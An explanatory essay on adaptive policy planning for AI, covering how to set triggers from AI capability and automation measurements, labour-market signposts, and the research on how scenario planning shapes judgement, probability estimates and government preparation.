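A policy that works in every scenario may be too expensive or may not exist. Planners can instead write an adaptive plan, which starts with a policy that suits present conditions and sets out what they will do if those conditions change. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described one version in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners work out when each policy would stop being good enough, which policies could replace it and how long the switch would take. They then choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger for each one, the value at which they will act.

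The right trigger depends on how long the response takes. Suppose 25,000 people a year lose their jobs to AI, the ministry's offices can help 100,000 a year, and expanding them takes two years. If job losses grow by 50% a year, the ministry must start expanding when they reach about 44,000 (100,000/1.5²). If they double every year, the trigger is 25,000 (100,000/2²), so the ministry must start now. With a trigger of 100,000, the expansion would start two years too late in both cases.

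Forecasts can help planners set triggers for action even when nobody trusts the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (April 2026), recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than planning around a single estimate. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey from a year earlier. A plan built around the earlier survey's date would have quickly become outdated. Planners can still use trends in computing power and investment to decide which scenarios deserve preparation. They can prepare for a scenario without first agreeing on its probability, as defence planners do for a conflict over Taiwan.

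Sarma and colleagues explain why officials often ignore forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any available policy would change that chance. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a different investment strategy.

Planners match the evidence to the type of decision. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells access to it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Governments can base help for workers on observed job losses, wages and productivity, but they need years to pass the necessary laws and build the capacity to deliver it. If AI suddenly automated much office work, retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might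 not appear in time.

Sarma and colleagues prefer to begin with investments that would be useful on any timeline, including technical expertise in government and independent testing of AI systems. They partly accept the argument that planners should prepare for the earliest plausible date because being late could be much worse than being early, but they warn that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. Badly designed early rules also do harm that is hard to see, such as stopping research before it starts.

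### Has AI reached RAND's sample triggers?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should make planners revise any scenario with slow AI progress. One is AI that can complete multi-week software projects on its own. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

The software trigger may be close by one measure. METR's longest time horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, while the OECD assumed seven. The horizon would reach two working weeks (80 hours) in early 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in autumn 2027 if it doubles every seven. METR's November update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when models had to design new tests for AI, METR's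 staff found none of the designs useful.

A time horizon of 80 hours wouldn't mean that AI can reliably carry out a two-week project, because the model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. The tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people who are new to it. If a repair takes a contractor eight hours and an employee who knows the code two hours, METR would record an eight-hour task, while the employer might record a two-hour one, even though the AI does the same work.

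OpenAI's figures come from tasks that its own researchers gave to AI agents. In October, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure, the agents' 50% horizon is only a few hours. They also succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%), a difference that a single average doesn't show.

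Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, and concludes that METR's chart is misleading about real work. The exact ratio is doubtful because the comparison relies on converting a general index of AI capability into task lengths, but a large gap is to be expected because METR uses tidy tasks while OpenAI uses whatever researchers need done. Planners can use METR's series to judge how fast AI is improving, but data like OpenAI's are a better guide to how much supervision a project needs.

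For the research trigger, the answer depends on what "substantially automated" means. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of AI research AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company did this. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and its model Claude judged how far AI had automated each kind of work, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. OpenAI reported its agents' total working time in *Research acceleration* (2026) in September. These figures give opposite answers:

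| Measure | Result | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research work that AI does with full autonomy, August 2026 | 0% | No |
| Anthropic's research work that AI leads under human supervision, August 2026 | 26% | No |
| Anthropic's research work in which AI at least collaborates, August 2026 | Over 90% | Yes |
| AI agents' share of all working time in OpenAI's research organisation, August 2026 | 76% | Yes |

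The 76% comes from OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday (3.1/4.1). It measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The AI-led share at Anthropic is probably closest to what Sarma and colleagues meant. It was below 1% in February, so it could pass 50% soon, but it relies on Claude's rating of its own contribution.

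METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This doesn't mean that AI does half of the research. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, but also if AI completed nothing alone and helped people do everything in half the time.

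### When a trigger is too precise

METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. This uncertainty makes it hard to apply a threshold of exactly two. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

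Time horizons have similar margins of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model whose time horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. A government that had set its trigger at a 40-hour working week couldn't have told whether the model had passed it. METR has since added longer tasks, but planners will face the same problem whenever AI becomes too capable for the available tests to measure well.

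Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed after any single one. They instead use indicators to structure regular reviews, in which officials consider several signals together. But officials can postpone a decision indefinitely in a review, especially when companies or ministers would rather not act. A reasonable compromise is to make cheap and reversible steps, such as commissioning an outside assessment, automatic and to require a decision on expensive ones within a fixed period.

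A usable trigger has to name the measure, the required success rate and who judges whether it has been met. For example, "AI can complete multi-week projects" could become "an independent tester finds that a public model completes 80-hour software tasks at least half the time". There would then be less argument about whether AI had reached the trigger, though people could still dispute whether it was the right one.

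### Signposts for social stability

AI capability is a poor signpost for social stability, because firms may adopt a capable system slowly or use it without dismissing anyone. The labour ministry needs signposts that distinguish its scenarios from one another:

| Signpost | Closed Doors | Empty Offices | Slow Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of school leavers who find a first job within a year | Falls | Falls | Steady |
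| Dismissals by large service companies | Steady | Rise sharply | Steady |
| Demand for retraining places from dismissed workers | Low | High | Low |

The ministry can't tell Closed Doors from Empty Offices just from a fall in the share of school leavers in work, so it also has to look at dismissals. A drop in advertisements for junior jobs would probably give an earlier warning than a rise in youth unemployment, because employers stop advertising before young people appear in the unemployment figures.

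These signposts show which scenario is developing, but not whether society can cope with it. To judge that, the ministry could track the steps of its loop: wage-tax revenue, the waiting time for benefits, the share of people who expect the state to help if they lose their job, and the share who pay their taxes on time. It could also track the components of Turchin's stress index. A fall in trust matters more when revenue is falling too, so officials should look at these measures together. They could start a review when any two worsen for three quarters in a row, which would reduce false alarms from a single bad survey.

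Sarma and colleagues suggest labour displacement, wages and productivity as evidence for economic policy, but set no trigger values. The ministry could choose provisional ones by looking at past shocks, such as the closure of a town's largest employer, and checking how far each indicator had moved before trust or public order deteriorated. Such cases would show which indicators move early enough to be useful, though not how a whole country would respond to AI.

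It may take years to establish whether AI is the reason employers hire fewer beginners, so the ministry also has to decide whether to act before it knows. A hiring subsidy could start without an answer, because young people without jobs need help whatever the cause. A tax on AI profits needs better evidence, since it would do little for beginners if employers had cut hiring because of high interest rates.

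## Does scenario planning improve judgement, and how can it mislead?

Experiments show that working with scenarios changes what people think and sometimes what they choose. There is much less evidence that their judgements become more accurate, and hardly any that their organisations get better results. Scenarios can also mislead people by making them too confident that a future they have imagined in detail will happen.

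### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

People who estimate a range tend to make it too narrow. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an American manufacturer whose marketing staff expected to sell between 23 and 35 units a day. The company built a highly automated factory for that range, but a recession pushed sales well below 23 and the factory made enormous losses. Advocates of scenario planning hope that a story about a recession would have made the staff widen their range.

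In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, who studies decision-making, published two experiments on how scenarios affect judgement. Business students chose a strategic issue, estimated ranges for figures such as market share or profit margin, and gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But the students had no control group, so some may have widened their ranges only because they were reconsidering their estimates.

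In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast quantities such as world population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario seemed to make people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

The two results can both be right, because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek also asked how confident people felt. A labour ministry economist could widen an estimate of job losses from 400,000–600,000 to 200,000–800,000 and still feel surer of it, because a scenario now explains how each end of the range could come about.

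Pairing opposite scenarios may worsen judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people made forecasts from a scenario, and some also saw a second scenario with the opposite outlook. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts from the original scenario and were more confident in them. This supports Shell's habit of not pairing a good future with a bad one.

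All these studies asked people to make forecasts, and at least the first two used students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied transport executives, government planners and other experts who were advising on real projects. The experts judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon, first before seeing any scenario, then after a morning spent on one, and again after hearing how the investments fared in the others.

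In the study at an American port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements (69%), yet their average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Their opinions usually shifted in line with the scenario they had been given. When they changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if it was useful in their scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it was wasteful. So anyone who gives a minister a single scenario to read is also influencing the minister's decision.

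The experts who were most certain beforehand changed about 36% of their judgements after one scenario, while everyone else changed roughly three quarters. Stubbornness may explain some of the gap, but part of it is automatic, because someone who is already completely certain can't become more certain.

### Do people choose differently?

In a third study, at a federal transport agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. The experts made 351 choices before and after discussing several scenarios:

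| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is some of the best evidence that scenarios affect decisions, but there was again no control group. The questionnaire also identified which options were more flexible, so the experts may have guessed what the exercise was meant to teach. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, so they contain less independent information than the significance tests assumed. And a flexible option isn't always better, since a ministry that keeps its retraining money in reserve could still be deciding how to use it when the layoffs begin.

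*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. The scenario group more often chose strategies that performed acceptably across the whole range of conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Planners looking for a robust policy want this effect, but it would be less welcome if the worst cases were very unlikely and expensive to guard against.

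Scenarios derived from simulations have had less testing. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments on scenario discovery and interviewed experts. People preferred simpler, more accurate scenarios. They accepted merging several model inputs into one condition to get them, but mainly when the inputs were similar in kind. The ministry could probably merge AI adoption by large firms with adoption by small ones, but merging adoption with the generosity of benefits would produce the kind of slanted rule that few ministers could use.

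In the interviews, experts found scenarios written from discussion easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought scenarios from simulations contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs. This is a reason to use both, but Parker and colleagues measured which scenarios people preferred and found useful, and these may not be the ones that would improve their decisions.

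### Do organisations get better results?

Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. Two were the conflicting studies of confidence. In the third, by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf in 2013, scenarios made participants less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and they rated their own decisions as better. In 2004 Schoemaker, one of the method's best-known advocates, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal".

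A 2001 field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits. But successful companies can more easily afford a planning department, so the profits may have come first. Few companies publish how they plan, and each team applies the method differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

Chance is an even bigger obstacle, because a good decision can turn out badly and most organisations face a given crisis only once. Even if scenario planning raised the chance of coping with a crisis from 50% to 60%, a large benefit, a trial would need nearly 400 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Nobody could run such a trial on national governments, so researchers will probably have to keep relying on changes in judgement as evidence.

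An exercise can also leave an organisation worse off. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* argues that scenarios that threaten the current strategy cause stress, and that managers who see no good alternative may relieve it by playing down the threat and carrying on as before. Officials who spend a day learning that retraining fails in the Closed Doors scenario could leave more attached to retraining than when they arrived. A facilitator should therefore leave time after the bad news to develop other policies.

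### How imagining a future inflates its probability

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years scoring political experts' forecasts. He sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better overall, but scenarios harmed their forecasts most.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise in which experts forecast whether Quebec would leave Canada. Their probabilities added up to 1, as they should, when the question offered only the basic outcomes. When Tetlock split these into more specific scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, the state of the economy and the level of hostility, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. After the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 1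 again, the foxes didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

For example, an expert might give Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. The expert then imagines six ways the country could break up, each of which seems 10% likely, and two ways it could stay together, each of which seems 40% likely. These estimates add up to 140%. Scaling them down to total 100% puts the chance of a break-up at 43% (60/140), more than twice the original estimate, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

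In LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect is larger for experts than for educated amateurs, for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and for more detailed stories. Scenarios about advanced AI usually have all three features. LeCompte describes the evidence of lower accuracy as limited, and reports that exercises focused on actual past conditions helped experts remember their own forecasts more accurately. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

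Some training may prevent the damage. Tetlock later helped run a team in a large American forecasting tournament. Volunteers received less than an hour of training a year, in either probability or scenario development, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. The scenario course covered driving forces and best and worst cases, but it also taught people to check that their probabilities added up to 100%. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) estimates that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, but he doesn't say how much of that came from scenarios. Planners who want probabilities should at least collect them before anyone presents a scenario, then ask people to justify any later change.

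### Why a more detailed story sounds more likely

A story with an added event can't be more probable than the same story without it. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in the early 1980s. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked some of the participants, mostly professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario only added an event to the first group's. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by providing a reason for it.

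The ministry's loop has five steps: lost revenue, benefit cuts, distrust, radical voting and tax evasion. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance that all five happen is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the writers add that a radical party wins the next election, and this has a 50% chance, the figure falls to 16%. Most readers would probably find the longer version more realistic.

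Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, accept that each detailed scenario has an "infinitesimal" chance of happening as written. They also warn that writing a scenario can strengthen its writers' existing beliefs, because the causes in it come from those beliefs. Similarly, Newby-Clark, Ross and Koehler note that people often predict when they will finish a task by imagining how the work will go, and typically underestimate the time. The ministry could make this mistake if it described in detail how its retraining offices would expand in two years but left out the recruitment problems.

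The opposite mistake is to dismiss an outcome because one story about it is improbable. Tax evasion could also spread because of a corruption scandal or a recession. If the loop has a 33% chance of running to the end, and these other causes give widespread evasion a 30% chance when it doesn't, the total probability is 53% (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3). Similarly, the improbability of a detailed AI story is only weak evidence that its outcome is unlikely.

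Detail also helps because people can only challenge what somebody has written down. "AI could undermine trust in the state" gives an opponent nothing specific to attack. With five steps on paper, a finance official can object that parliament would almost certainly agree on a tax before it cut benefits. If the chance of the second step is 20% instead of 80%, the probability of the whole chain falls from 33% to 8%. The ministry also learns from the objection where action would help most. Wright and Goodwin similarly argue that knowing how events cause one another lets planners look beyond past trends, which they couldn't do with probabilities alone.

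Schoemaker goes further and sees the fallacy as useful. A manager who is too sure of one future will take another seriously only if it feels believable, and a vivid story makes it feel that way. The fallacy then counteracts the manager's overconfidence. This explains why scenarios can widen people's ranges, but nothing guarantees that the two biases will be the same size, so a minister who had ignored mass unemployment might leave the workshop expecting it.

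### Does "plausible" mean anything different from "probable"?

Scenario planners ask for plausible futures because they hope this will free people from thinking about odds. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, 2025). Participants considered either further waves of the virus or the British housing market, and gave high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Some had to give extreme values that were still "probable", others "plausible" values, and others "surprising" ones.

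In the experiment, the "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar values, while the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones. A follow-up confirmed that people understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. A workshop that asks for plausible extremes may therefore discard the same futures a forecaster would. The writer Stewart Brand observed at Tetlock's 2015 class that reality, unlike scenarios, doesn't have to be plausible. Workshops could easily ask for surprising extremes instead, but the experiment shows only that this made answers more extreme, not more accurate.

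### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Climate researchers argued 25 years ago about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its next assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

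Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers can't judge how much to spend on avoiding a danger without some idea of its probability, and that if experts don't provide one, readers will make up their own. For example, a reader who treated every temperature in the IPCC's range of 1.4–5.8°C as equally likely would conclude that warming had a 52% chance of exceeding 3.5°C (2.3/4.4), which no scientist had claimed.

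Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can often base probabilities on repeated observations, but the twenty-first century will happen only once, and its emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make. Probabilities for such scenarios would be opinions that readers would mistake for measurements.

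The use of a later scenario, RCP8.5, mostly supports Schneider's worry. The name refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre by 2100. Its designers described a world with high population growth, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal, at the upper end of projections that assumed no climate policy. Many later studies nevertheless called it "business as usual", so readers mistook an extreme case for the expected one. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading. RCP8.5 generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while the policies of the time were projected to lead to about 3°C.

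Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's path, and considered it useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios might not have prevented the confusion, because coal use had been growing quickly when RCP8.5 appeared in 2011 and a panel of experts might well have rated it as likely.

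The same arguments apply to AI scenarios. Someone who agrees with Schneider would want the British government to say how likely Take-Off is. Otherwise, one department may assume that each of the five scenarios has a 20% chance, while another drops the ones it finds far-fetched, in effect giving them a probability of zero. CNAS (2017), a Washington security think tank, similarly complained that American defence officials used scenarios to encourage creative thinking without assessing their likelihood. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because they can be misunderstood. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman (2018) recalls an American general who still regretted, years after the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, not insisting on figures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had described its chances as "fair", and others misunderstood the word.

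One answer, following Grübler and Nakicenovic, is that the probability of an AI arms race depends on what governments do next, including the government reading the scenario. Sarma and colleagues also advise planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their AI crises, and point out that anyone who trusts a forecast can add them later.

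Tetlock says that hardly anyone does much better than chance on questions about five years ahead. Probabilities for 2030 could therefore contain some information, while those for 2040 would be mostly guesswork.

A sensible compromise is to assign probabilities to a few checkable events but not to the stories. The British government, for example, could ask several groups of forecasters for the chance that unemployment exceeds 10% by 2030, and publish each answer with its date so that readers can see how far the groups disagree. Each scenario's description should also state its conditions, since "if coal use grows fivefold" is much harder to misread than "business as usual". A story as well known as *AI 2027* could become a default, as RCP8.5 did, even if its authors keep revising their dates.

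### When governments prepare for the wrong crisis

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government wrote 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve were about terrorism, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, while officials were still building the system around these scenarios.

However, the scenarios skewed preparations less than the count of 12 out of 15 suggests. Officials had used them to draft a list of 36 capabilities. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 30 of these were relevant to all types of emergency. Emergency workers need to communicate, evacuate people and treat the injured after both bombings and storms. A narrow set of scenarios can therefore lead to broadly useful preparations, as long as planners ask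 what the scenarios have in common.

The British government made a different mistake before COVID-19. Its risk register included a new infectious disease, but officials had imagined it as a small outbreak. In the 2017 *National Risk Register*, they estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill 20,000 to 750,000 people, but that an emerging infectious disease would make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Nearly all the large-scale planning was therefore for influenza. COVID-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in Britain.

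According to the government's 2011 pandemic strategy, its plans could be adapted to other diseases such as SARS. The strategy also assumed that a new influenza virus would spread too quickly to stop and that trying would waste resources. This made it easy to neglect mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. Officials discussed quarantine and contact tracing in 2016 during Exercise Alice, a simulated coronavirus outbreak, but the main strategy stayed the same.

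In 2024 the official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios instead of a single "reasonable worst case" for each risk. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the national security risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an estimated chance below one in 100,000 a year. But the government now also assesses its general ability to respond. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its response capabilities and, for the first time, had people look for weaknesses in the assessment.

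The British case is a warning to the ministry about the size of the changes in its scenarios, as well as the variety of scenarios. The ministry could include Empty Offices in its set, assume that 20,000 people lose their jobs, and be no better prepared for 900,000 job losses than if it had left the scenario out. Planners should ask what would change if each scenario were ten times larger.

### Can a published scenario change what happens?

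People react to descriptions of the future. In Wright and Goodwin's example, a forecast that one party will win an election may change how people vote and so turn out wrong. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies came to use it as a timetable, because each expected to fall behind if it missed the next step.

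Scenarios about AI could encourage a race in much the same way. If American officials read that China will soon build superintelligence, they may speed up their own programme, and Chinese officials will see them do it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that merely talking about an AI race is risky because it can make governments less willing to cooperate and companies less willing to take time over safety.

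The Cold War is evidence that fear of an imagined lead can have this effect. In the late 1950s, many American officials expected the Soviet Union to build far more long-range missiles than it did. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States had built a larger nuclear arsenal than it would have needed with better information about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet Union had then reacted to the American build-up. The fear came from intelligence estimates and political argument as well as from scenarios, so this case is better evidence for the mechanism than for the power of any particular story.

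For AI scenarios, the evidence so far concerns who reads them. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, indicated in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which was meant to warn against a race. There seems to be no study showing that this or any other published scenario has made a government or company speed up or slow down AI development. Such an effect would be hard to prove because officials and executives also see new AI systems, rivals' announcements and investment figures. Researchers could at least test whether reading a scenario changes officials' views by giving some a scenario about a race and others one about an agreement, then asking both groups how much they would spend on safety checks.

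The ministry would face a smaller version of this problem if it published Closed Doors. School leavers might avoid training for office jobs, and employers who then couldn't find beginners would have another reason to use AI. Or parliament might respond to the publicity by subsidising junior jobs, and the scenario would never happen. The ministry can't know which reaction will be stronger, but it can publish the scenario with the policies that would prevent it, so that readers can support those policies instead of only protecting themselves.
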